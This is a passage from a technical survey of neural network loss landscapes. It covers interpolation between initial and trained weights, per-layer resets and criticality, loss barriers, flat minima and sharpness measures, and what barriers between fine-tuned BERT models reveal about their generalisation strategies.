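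So about 2% of the way through training, this model had already settled into a basin firmly enough that changing one row of text did not send it to another. A new data order is a much larger disturbance and could still have done so. The comparison with separate seeds also makes the result look stronger than it is, because different initial weights put the hidden units in different orders, which raises the barrier between seeds. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that takes copies of a language model from a series of early checkpoints and trains them on different data orders.

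Similar outputs don't show that two training runs are in the same basin, because two models can make nearly the same predictions with their units in a different order, and so have a loss barrier between them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found highly consistent training dynamics across 50 runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the models' predictions word by word. Predictions from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again, though not in the smaller models.

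Longer pre-training does not always make later training more predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from pre-training checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, disturbing one copy each time. On two language-understanding tasks, the barriers were highest for the model with the most pre-training. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle when it learns something new.

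## Do individual layers behave like the whole network?

All the lines so far have moved every weight at once. Layer-wise interpolation moves a single layer ℓ, or a block of neighbouring layers, from its initial to its final weights and leaves the rest of the network trained:

θ_α^(ℓ) = (1 − α)θ_0^(ℓ) + αθ_T^(ℓ), with θ_α^(k) = θ_T^(k) for every other layer k.

At α = 1 this is still the trained network, but at α = 0 it is a trained network with one untrained layer, a combination that never occurred during training. So a barrier on such a line can't be an obstacle SGD had to get past. The curve measures how much the trained network depends on what one layer learned, given what the other layers learned.

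The loss curve for a single layer can look very different from the curve for the whole network. In the two-weight network y = w₁w₂x, when both weights move from 0.1 to 1, the loss falls slowly at first and is 0.49 halfway. If w₁ stays at its trained value of 1 and only w₂ moves, the loss is 0.81(1 − α)², which falls fastest at the start and is 0.20 halfway.

The difference between moving one layer and moving all of them grows with depth. In Wang and colleagues' account of the plateau, the signal scales as α^r when all r layers move, but as α when only one does. If the trained signal is 100 times the bias gap, a ten-layer network's error starts to fall at α = 0.60 when all layers move and at α = 0.01 when one moves.

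Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, proved that for a linear network of any depth with squared error, the loss is convex along any line that changes only one layer. If the trained weights are at a minimum, the loss therefore cannot rise on the way to them. A barrier can occur only if the network differs from this case, for example by having ReLU units, or if several layers move together.

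### Resetting one layer

The simplest version of the test uses only the α = 0 end of each line. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its initial weights and measured the test error without retraining. They also tried replacing the layer's weights with fresh random ones. They called a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely raised the test error and "critical" otherwise. In the 2022 journal version, they renamed the ambient layers "robust".

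In a fully connected network for MNIST with three hidden layers of 256 units, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any other layer to its initial weights did little harm, but giving any layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance. When Lucas and colleagues interpolated the whole network, however, they got much the same curve from a different random start. A layer's original random weights probably still produce roughly the features that the next layer learned to use, while new ones scramble them. This doesn't matter when every layer is random, because no trained layer depends on those features.

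Wider networks had more robust layers, though the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In VGGs, the critical layers were near the input. In ResNets they were spread through the network, often in the first residual block of each stage, where the image size changes. The network still worked well when many of the other residual blocks were given fresh random weights, probably because the residual connection carries most of the signal past them. The distance a layer's weights had moved did not explain whether that layer was critical.

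Individual blocks mattered less in deeper networks. The table gives test errors for ResNets trained without batch normalisation or weight decay. The last three columns cover all residual blocks except the first in each stage. They show the average error after resetting one of these blocks, the error when all of them stay at their initial weights throughout training, and the error when the network is trained without them.

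| Network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

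Much of a standard ResNet-152's depth is unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Training the network without 46 of its 50 residual blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Harmless resets do not add up to a harmless whole. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers together, performance usually collapsed, although they could reset about half of the layers at once if they chose every other one. A quadratic approximation shows how this can happen. Close to the trained weights, moving layer ℓ by δ_ℓ raises the loss by about

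½ δ_ℓᵀH_ℓℓδ_ℓ,

where H_ℓℓ is the part of the Hessian that belongs to that layer. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) uses a term of this kind to derive the barrier for a single layer. Moving two layers adds a cross term, δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂. Suppose each layer has one weight with a curvature of 1, and H₁₂ is 0.9. Moving either weight by 1 raises the loss by 0.5, but moving both raises it by 1.9. If they move in opposite directions, the rise is only 0.1. The curve for the whole network therefore can't be worked out from the curves for its layers.

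In some ResNet-50s trained with weight decay or batch normalisation, resetting a layer to its weights from the end of the first epoch often hurt performance more than resetting it to its initialisation. On CIFAR-10, the weights in such a network were further from the initialisation after one epoch than at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that aggressive early learning makes large changes to the weights or the stored batch-normalisation statistics, and that the network later rebalances its layers. This resembles Frankle's finding that a loss barrier appears when the interpolation starts from weights a little way into training. The stored statistics could be partly responsible for both results.

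*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same test to language models. It replaces single layers of a fine-tuned model with their earlier versions and finds that the same layers are critical regardless of the fine-tuning data.

### Module criticality

A reset shows what happens at one end of the line but not how far a layer can move back before performance suffers. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, measured this distance and combined it with the layer's tolerance to noise. Their modules are single convolutional or fully connected layers. The criticality of module i is

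μ_i = min α²‖θ_T^(i) − θ_0^(i)‖² / σ².

The minimum is over α and σ from 0 to 1 that keep the average training error at or below a threshold ε when module i has the weights θ_α^(i) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. All other modules keep their trained weights. The criticality of the network is the sum of its modules' criticalities.

Suppose a module's weights moved a distance of 10 during training. If they can be moved back to α = 0.1 and still tolerate noise of 0.1, the module's criticality is at most 1²/0.1², or 100. If the lowest ratio comes from α = 0.8 with noise of 0.05, its criticality is 8²/0.05², or 25,600. If the weights can be moved all the way back to their initial values, its criticality is zero, however far they moved in training.

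Chatterji and colleagues expected networks with low criticality to generalise well because a network that could have kept most of its layers near their random weights has, in effect, fitted less to the training data. They support this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee on error on new data. With m training examples, the bound's main term is √(μ/(4(m − 1))), where μ is a slightly different version of the network's criticality. Even their lowest measured criticality on CIFAR-10, 170,000, makes this term 0.92. With ε set to 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% error and so guarantees nothing. The case for the measure therefore depends on how well it ranks networks.

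Here are their CIFAR-10 results, sorted by the gap between test and training error:

| Network | Gap | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.61% | 220,000 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3% | 170,000 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4% | 630,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 180,000 |
| VGG-16 | 7.47% | 270,000 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8% | 410,000 |
| VGG-11 | 8.51% | 280,000 |
| Fully connected (II) | 26.45% | 6,200,000 |
| Fully connected (I) | 29.83% | 5,700,000 |

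Chatterji and colleagues scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Criticality scored 0.55. The next best measure, which uses distance and noise tolerance but doesn't move the weights back along the line, scored 0.42, and distance from initialisation alone scored 0.38. On CIFAR-100, criticality again scored 0.55.

The score on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the two fully connected networks, which generalise so much worse than the others that 14 of the 36 pairs are easy to order. Among the seven convolutional networks, τ falls to 0.33. Criticality still beats the other measures there, but seven networks are too few to establish much. ResNet-101 is the clearest failure, with the third-smallest generalisation gap but the highest criticality of the seven.

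### Blocks with barriers

Vlaar and Frankle used the same idea to look for barriers. They divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into four blocks, each containing several convolutional layers, and interpolated one block at a time between its initial and trained weights. The loss had barriers along some of these lines, but only a plateau along the line for the whole network.

For the same architecture, Chatterji and colleagues had plotted loss and error while interpolating one critical module, one non-critical module and all modules together. In each case, both rose steadily from the trained weights to the initial ones. The two results are compatible because a block contains several layers whose weights multiply, so it can have a barrier even if none of its layers has one when interpolated alone.

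A block-wise line can also reach a higher loss than the whole-network line, possibly because the layers after the moving block are fully trained, though this explanation is untested. When all the layers move, the signal fades and the network's predictions become vague, but when only one block moves, the trained layers after it may turn distorted features into confident mistakes. A ten-class network that always puts one logit 5 above the rest has a loss of 4.56, twice the 2.30 of a network that gives every class equal probability, although both have an error of 90%. Stored batch-normalisation statistics may also contribute, since interpolating them alone reproduced one block's curve.

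They also plotted block-wise curves for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues' error rates measure more directly how depth changes the importance of a single block.

Vlaar and Frankle tested whether these barriers were a sign of bad training by using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the parts of the ResNet-18 that had them (blocks 2 and 3 and the first half of block 4). The barriers disappeared, but test accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.1%, so removing barriers does not necessarily improve a network. The experiment does not show that barriers are useful either, because the lower learning rate could have removed the barriers and reduced accuracy independently. It probably left the blocks closer to their initial weights, which makes a barrier less likely, and it may have left them undertrained, which lowers accuracy.

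### Resetting a block and retraining

In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle gave one block of a trained ResNet-18 new random weights and then retrained the whole network. They call the result "the adversarial effect of partial pre-training". The shares of weights in the table are calculated for a standard ResNet-18.

| Starting point | Share of weights reset | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 100% | 92.2% ± 0.2 |
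| Block 1 reset | 1% | 91.8% ± 0.2 |
| Block 2 reset | 5% | 91.8% ± 0.2 |
| Block 3 reset | 19% | 92.4% ± 0.2 |
| Block 4 reset | 75% | 91.0% ± 0.3 |

Before rounding, the four results for reset blocks range from 90.97% to 92.35%. Only the drop for block 4 is large compared with the variation between runs. The drops for blocks 1 and 2 are small, and resetting block 3 caused no drop, so "adversarial" is too strong for the overall pattern.

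Each retraining run starts at the same point as a block-wise line, with one block random and the rest trained. The line leads from there to the trained network, which is about 92.2% accurate, but when block 4 was reset, SGD reached a less accurate network. The barriers don't predict how much accuracy is lost after retraining. Block 3 had a barrier but lost no accuracy, while block 1 had none and lost 0.4 points.

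The experiment doesn't explain why accuracy falls. The trained blocks may have become specialised to features that the reset destroyed, or training may generalise worse when it starts with most of the data already learned. Starting from partly trained weights isn't always harmful. When Vlaar and Frankle restarted training from the top of a barrier, where every layer was partly trained, accuracy improved in networks without weight decay.

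Recent experiments with transformers find differences in recovery speed rather than final accuracy. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 25 million weights to search graphs and memorise random sequences. They then reset one type of component throughout the network and retrained the whole network on the search task. Every version returned to near-perfect accuracy. Recovery was fastest after they reset the feed-forward layers and slowest after they reset all of attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Because accuracy was so close to its maximum, a drop in accuracy as small as the one in the ResNet-18 could hardly have shown up on this task.

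*What Survives the Reset* (2026) does the opposite, copying parts of a trained language model into a randomly initialized one before further training. The first layer plus six attention heads involved in copying repeated text gave 79% of the benefit of starting from the full trained model, compared with 37% for the first layer plus six randomly chosen heads. On the same scale, the first layer alone gave only about 14%, so testing it by itself would have missed most of its value.

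### Averaging one layer of two trained networks

Adilova and colleagues extended the layer-wise test to pairs of trained networks. They trained ResNet-18s without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and replaced one layer of the first network with that layer's average across the two networks. Averaging any single layer produced no barrier, although averaging the whole networks did. When they averaged more and more layers, starting from either end of the network, the barrier came from the middle layers. A VGG-11 gave similar results.

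Their convexity theorem can't explain this, even for linear networks. It limits the loss along the path using the losses at its two ends, and the far end is a hybrid of the two networks, which may perform badly. In the two-weight example, take the trained network (2, 0.5) and move only w₂ towards its value in (0.5, 2). The loss is 2.25 halfway and 9 at the end, so the curve is convex, but the loss at its midpoint is far higher than the 0.316 reached by averaging both weights. Adilova and colleagues measured only midpoints in the main comparison. When they replaced a layer of a ResNet-18 completely, the loss rose for some layers, the same ones that Zhang and colleagues had found to be critical. Random changes of the same size did not raise the loss.

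Language models had more exceptions. In a 12-layer GPT-like model, most layers could be averaged one at a time without a barrier, but some early layers could not when the two networks had different initial weights and a low learning rate. When the first and last layers shared their weights, averaging the last layer alone produced a barrier as high as averaging the whole network. Smaller Pythia models also had a sizeable barrier at the last layer, though their first and last layers don't share weights.

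## Can the shape of the line predict how well a network generalises?

A network generalises well if it performs well on data it didn't see in training. The usual measure is test accuracy, and the generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Researchers have used straight lines to support three separate claims about generalisation:

- The shape of the line from initialisation to the trained weights predicts test accuracy.
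- A wide region of low loss around the trained weights, known as a flat minimum, predicts test accuracy.
- Two trained networks with no barrier between them handle new data in similar ways.

The evidence is against the claim that the shape of the line from initialisation predicts how well a network generalises. The evidence is mixed on whether flat minima predict generalisation, and better, though still narrow, for barriers between trained networks.

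### The line from initialisation

Vlaar and Frankle made the most thorough comparison of line shape with test accuracy. They started with their standard ResNet-18, whose line has a plateau and which reaches 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and recorded the effect on the line's shape and the accuracy. A block-wise barrier is a barrier on a line along which only one block of layers changes its weights.

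| Change | Shape of the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | No barrier | Higher |
| Start from weights trained on random labels, without weight decay | Higher barriers | Lower |
| Use less training data | No barrier, or lower block-wise barriers | Lower |
| Leave out data augmentation | Lower block-wise barriers | Lower |
| Use a deeper ResNet | Higher block-wise barriers | Higher |
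| Leave out batch normalisation | No barrier | Lower |
| Widen a fully connected network | No barrier | Often higher |

The first two rows suggest that barriers go with poor generalisation. For the random-label row, Vlaar and Frankle trained the network to memorise random labels, then started an ordinary training run from those weights. The next three rows suggest that barriers go with good generalisation. Using less data and removing augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) each reduced both barriers and accuracy, while extra depth raised both.

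The full summary covers 15 changes, including the weight-decay and learning-rate sweeps. Seven gave no barrier, and accuracy rose in three of those and fell in four.

The same change in initialisation can give a line with or without a barrier, depending on weight decay. Vlaar and Frankle initialised one of a network's four blocks at a time with weights trained on random labels, and the rest of the network with ordinary random weights. Accuracy rose slightly when that block was the last one and fell when it was one of the first blocks. Without weight decay, changing the last block gave a line with no barrier, while changing the others gave barriers. With a weight decay of 0.0005, changing the last block gave a barrier and changing the others gave plateaus.

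Accuracy can also stay the same while the shape changes. Vlaar and Frankle trained fully connected networks to separate two interlocking spirals of points. When they widened the layers that had barriers, the barrier for the whole network disappeared, but every version had a test accuracy of 100%.

The shape can't determine test accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the trained network, while the shape also depends on where the line starts. The ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights has a single test accuracy, but its loss curve is smooth when the line starts from those weights and has a plateau when it starts from new random ones.

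The shape could still be correlated with accuracy across networks whose lines all start from their own initialisations. Lucas and colleagues looked for such a correlation in their large collection of trained networks and saw no clear pattern. Fully connected networks on MNIST averaged 97.14% test accuracy with the MLI property and 96.94% without it. For VGGs on CIFAR-10, the averages were 76.99% with it and 75.83% without it.

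The reported spread around these averages is 0.015 to 0.018 for MNIST and 0.082 to 0.084 for CIFAR-10. These are presumably fractions, or about 2 and 8 percentage points, because networks with such varied settings could hardly agree to within a tenth of a point. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a random network with the MLI property would be more accurate than a random one without it about 54% of the time on CIFAR-10. Even this small advantage could come from the learning rate or the optimiser, which affect both accuracy and the shape of the line.

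### Why pre-training looks like support

Pre-training, or training on one dataset before moving to another, is the most persuasive case for the claim because it removes the plateau and improves accuracy, but it changes several things at once. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them on photographs, clip art, sketches and chest X-rays. They also cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes that the pre-trained features might recognise.

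On photographs and clip art, smaller blocks reduced the accuracy advantage of pre-training, as expected if the network was reusing its features. On sketches, the advantage did not shrink. As the blocks got smaller, pre-trained networks trained at about the same speed, while networks that started from random weights slowed down sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that some of the benefit of pre-trained weights comes from low-level statistics, as well as from reusable features. A smooth line doesn't distinguish between these benefits.

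Partial pre-training does not help in proportion to how much of the network is pre-trained. When Vlaar and Frankle started a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights with only the first block random, it reached 89.97%, well below the 92.2% it reached from entirely random weights. With only the last block random, it reached 92.78%. Some of the lines from these initial weights to the trained weights had barriers, but the barriers were not correlated with accuracy.

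Plotting the line for one layer at a time might help with a more modest task, choosing which layers to shrink. In a VGG-11 with a test accuracy of 91.93%, halving the width of all the layers without barriers lowered accuracy to 91.73%, while narrowing just one layer with a barrier lowered it to 91.53%. But these differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and the pattern did not hold for ResNet-18.

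### Small batches, large batches and flat minima

Training and test data are different samples, so their loss landscapes differ slightly. The argument for flat minima is that this difference raises the test loss less when the curvature is low. Suppose the training loss along one direction is ½ax², and the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.1. A network at the training minimum, x = 0, then has an extra test loss of ½a(0.1)². This is 0.005 if the curvature a is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100.

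In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues used a straight line to look for this effect. They trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech and CIFAR images, using Adam with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Small batches gave higher test accuracy for all six networks, by between 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 points on CIFAR-100.

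For each network, they plotted the loss along a line through one small-batch solution, at α = 0, and one large-batch solution, at α = 1. The line ran from α = −1 to α = 2 to show both sides of each minimum. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution.

A line covers only one direction, so Keskar and colleagues also searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. Within the box, a weight w could change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). Their measure of sharpness is

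100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution).

For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measured sharpness was 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones. If the loss at the solution is close to zero, tiny changes to the weights could raise it by about 0.3 and 7 respectively. The steep directions made up only around 5% of the space, so a line in a random direction could easily miss them.

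In one experiment, they trained with small batches first and then switched to large ones. Switching after only a few epochs gave solutions that were still sharp and no more accurate than those from large batches alone. The first few epochs therefore didn't determine how flat the final minimum would be.

Flatness may not be the reason small batches did better. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch, while a batch containing a tenth of the data gives 10. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments in which researchers attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by training for more updates. With a suitably scaled learning rate and a warm-up, ImageNet training lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192.

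### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Because a ReLU unit's output scales with its input, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the curvature of the loss arbitrarily large.

The two-weight network shows this if we add a ReLU between its layers, so that y = w₂ReLU(w₁x). For positive w₁ the loss is still (1 − w₁w₂)², and at any solution the largest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²).

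| w₁, w₂ | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | Loss after raising both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| 10, 0.1 | 200 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 100, 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.044 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, yet the last is 5,000 times as sharp as the first. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature doesn't help, because Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every such minimum.

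The objection shows that raw sharpness can't explain generalisation by itself. Sharpness could still be a useful guide in practice, since ordinary training might never produce such lopsided networks. But Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, found that the scale of the weights does distort comparisons between networks trained in the ordinary way.

"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" repeated Keskar and colleagues' interpolation between small-batch and large-batch solutions, using a nine-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192. The large-batch solution looked sharper without weight decay, as Keskar and colleagues had found, but the small-batch solution looked sharper with it. Small batches gave better test accuracy in both cases, so the apparent sharpness had no consistent relation to generalisation.

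The cause was the size of the weights. Small batches give about 390 updates per epoch, while large ones give only six or seven. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, so the small-batch network ends with larger weights. With weight decay, each update also shrinks the weights, so the small-batch network ends with smaller ones. Batch normalisation cancels these differences in scale, but a step of fixed length changes small weights by a larger proportion, so the loss appears to rise faster.

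Li and colleagues proposed filter normalisation as a remedy. They choose a random direction in weight space and rescale each filter in it to the length of the corresponding filter in the trained network:

d_ij ← d_ij · ‖θ_ij‖ / ‖d_ij‖,

where d_ij is filter j of layer i in the random direction and θ_ij is the same filter in the network. A step then changes every filter by the same proportion. The last column of the table above shows the effect, with an identical rise in loss for all three versions of the two-weight network.

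With filter normalisation, the large-batch solutions were a little sharper than the small-batch ones and had higher test error, with or without weight decay. This restores a weaker form of the link between flatness and generalisation. The differences were subtle, the comparison was mostly by eye, and random directions can miss the few steep ones. The comparison also replaces the original method's single line through both solutions with a separate random line through each.

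### Flatness in 2025 and 2026

Several newer measures of flatness don't change when the weights are rescaled. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature of the last layer by the squared size of its weights. In the two-weight network this gives w₂² × 2w₁², which equals 2 at every solution. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead uses the Fisher information matrix to measure distance between networks, so that the distance reflects how much their predicted probabilities differ.

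The strongest recent evidence linking flatness to generalisation comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and learns to generalise much later. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a study in which relative flatness consistently predicted when generalisation would begin. Preventing the network from becoming flatter also hindered its move from memorising to generalising, and this is better evidence that flatness plays a causal role than a correlation would be.

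Flatness does not reliably predict generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares ResNet-18s and VGG-19s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, using sharpness measures that allow for rescaling. Among networks trained without weight decay, augmentation or SAM, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. But networks trained with these techniques were often sharper and still generalised better. A correlation between flatness and generalisation within one group of networks can therefore disappear or reverse when groups are combined.

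Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, found a similar limit when they compared optimisers. They trained a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs for each optimiser. Within each optimiser, at a fixed learning rate, a measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.45 to 0.69. Sharpness therefore accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap (the squared correlations).

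The correlation did not hold across optimisers. At a fixed learning rate, Muon's solutions were less than half as sharp as SGD's, but the generalisation gap did not shrink comparably. When the learning rate decayed during training, the correlation disappeared even among networks trained with the same optimiser. This limits the practical use of flatness, because decay also produced the most accurate networks, raising SGD's accuracy from 80% to 92%.

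*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, in some convex problems, a method that seeks flat minima finds one and still generalises worse than ordinary gradient descent. Current evidence supports using flatness to compare networks trained in nearly the same way, and only with a measure that accounts for rescaling.

### Freezing early weights

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether early training produces a kind of flatness that later training destroys. They took the layers nearest the input from early, middle and late epochs, froze them, and retrained the remaining layers. They then measured how the loss changed when they perturbed the inputs. The loss was flattest with the layers from early epochs and steepest with those from late epochs.

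They based two training methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet on this finding. One freezes the layers nearest the input early in training. The other resets those layers to an early checkpoint partway through training, then trains them at a lower learning rate. On ImageNet images degraded by effects such as noise and blur, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. SAM reached only 39.8%.

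On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both methods reduced a MobileNetV2's errors on damaged images but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 84.6% to 84.2%. Unlike Keskar and colleagues, Yang and colleagues measured flatness with respect to changes in the inputs, not the weights. Their results show that early weights can be worth keeping, but not that a flat region in weight space is the reason.

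### Do networks in the same basin behave alike?

The shape of the line between two trained networks is more clearly related to how the networks behave. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks that started from the same ImageNet weights, but they did find barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. The pre-trained pairs also made more of the same mistakes and had more similar features. For ResNet-50s trained on chest X-rays, feature similarity in an early stage was 0.82 for a pre-trained pair and 0.009 for a pair trained from scratch, on a scale from 0 to 1.

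The shared pre-trained weights could explain both the missing barrier and the similar features, so this result doesn't show that sharing a basin makes networks behave alike. A better test would be to compare networks that all start from the same pre-trained weights and check whether those separated by barriers behave differently.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a language model. They used 100 copies from an earlier study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the random initial weights of their final layer.

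All the copies did similarly well on ordinary test sentence pairs. But a model can often get these right by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". On a diagnostic set of such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

To look for basins, Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between each pair of models, which is the largest rise of the loss above its chord on any segment of the line between them. In the earlier invented curve with losses of 2.3, 1.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the bump in the middle is 0.3 above the chord of the whole line, but 0.8 above the chord from the second point to the fourth.

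The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high ones between them. One cluster mostly relied on shared words, while the other was sensitive to sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues calculated the barriers from the loss on ordinary sentences, so the clusters reflected a difference in behaviour on data they hadn't used in the calculation. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the diagnostic set much better than sharpness did. Models trained to recognise paraphrases or grammatical sentences also formed clusters with different behaviour.

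The clusters formed early enough to be useful during training. In the paraphrase task, models near the centre of the word-matching cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so longer training would not have corrected them. Models near its edge sometimes drifted towards the other cluster.

Juneja and colleagues found that the clusters explain only some of the spread in diagnostic accuracy. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the barriers may partly reflect how well the models had learned the original task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) states the result more strongly, treating the split by barriers and the split by diagnostic accuracy as essentially the same.

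### What a barrier implies, and what its absence implies

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, proposed as a general rule that two networks without linear mode connectivity use different mechanisms. They define a mechanism by the changes to an input that leave the network's output the same. For example, a network that recognises birds by the sky behind them will ignore changes to the bird. They also found that a network can still rely on a misleading cue like this after further training on new data. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites this work and the BERT clusters as evidence that barriers reflect differences in how networks generalise.

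The rule can't apply to raw weights, because reordering units or rescaling layers can create a barrier without changing the function the network computes. The BERT comparison probably avoids most of this problem, because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights, so their units should have stayed in much the same order.

The absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on new data either. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) found large regions around trained networks where the outputs on a given dataset hardly change. In one small ReLU network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far within such a region as in a random direction before the outputs changed noticeably.

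Flat regions of the loss can be misleading. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the loss. If two networks differ only in those weights, the MNIST loss is constant along the line between them, yet they could respond very differently to an image with a bright corner.

A network on the line between two others can perform better than both. *BUMP* reports this for pairs of wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, after the units of one were reordered to match the other. About a tenth of the way along the line, test accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points over 50 pairs. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the direction towards another trained network contains some useful information. Gains were often larger for networks that had not finished training.

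A line is most useful for choosing between trained networks when it replaces a test that can't be run yet. The line from initialisation doesn't help, because measuring the trained networks' accuracy on held-out data is quicker and answers the question directly. Barriers between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights can be more helpful, because they may show that models with similar scores have learned different strategies. Identifying the better strategy still takes a diagnostic test like the one with the swapped sentences.
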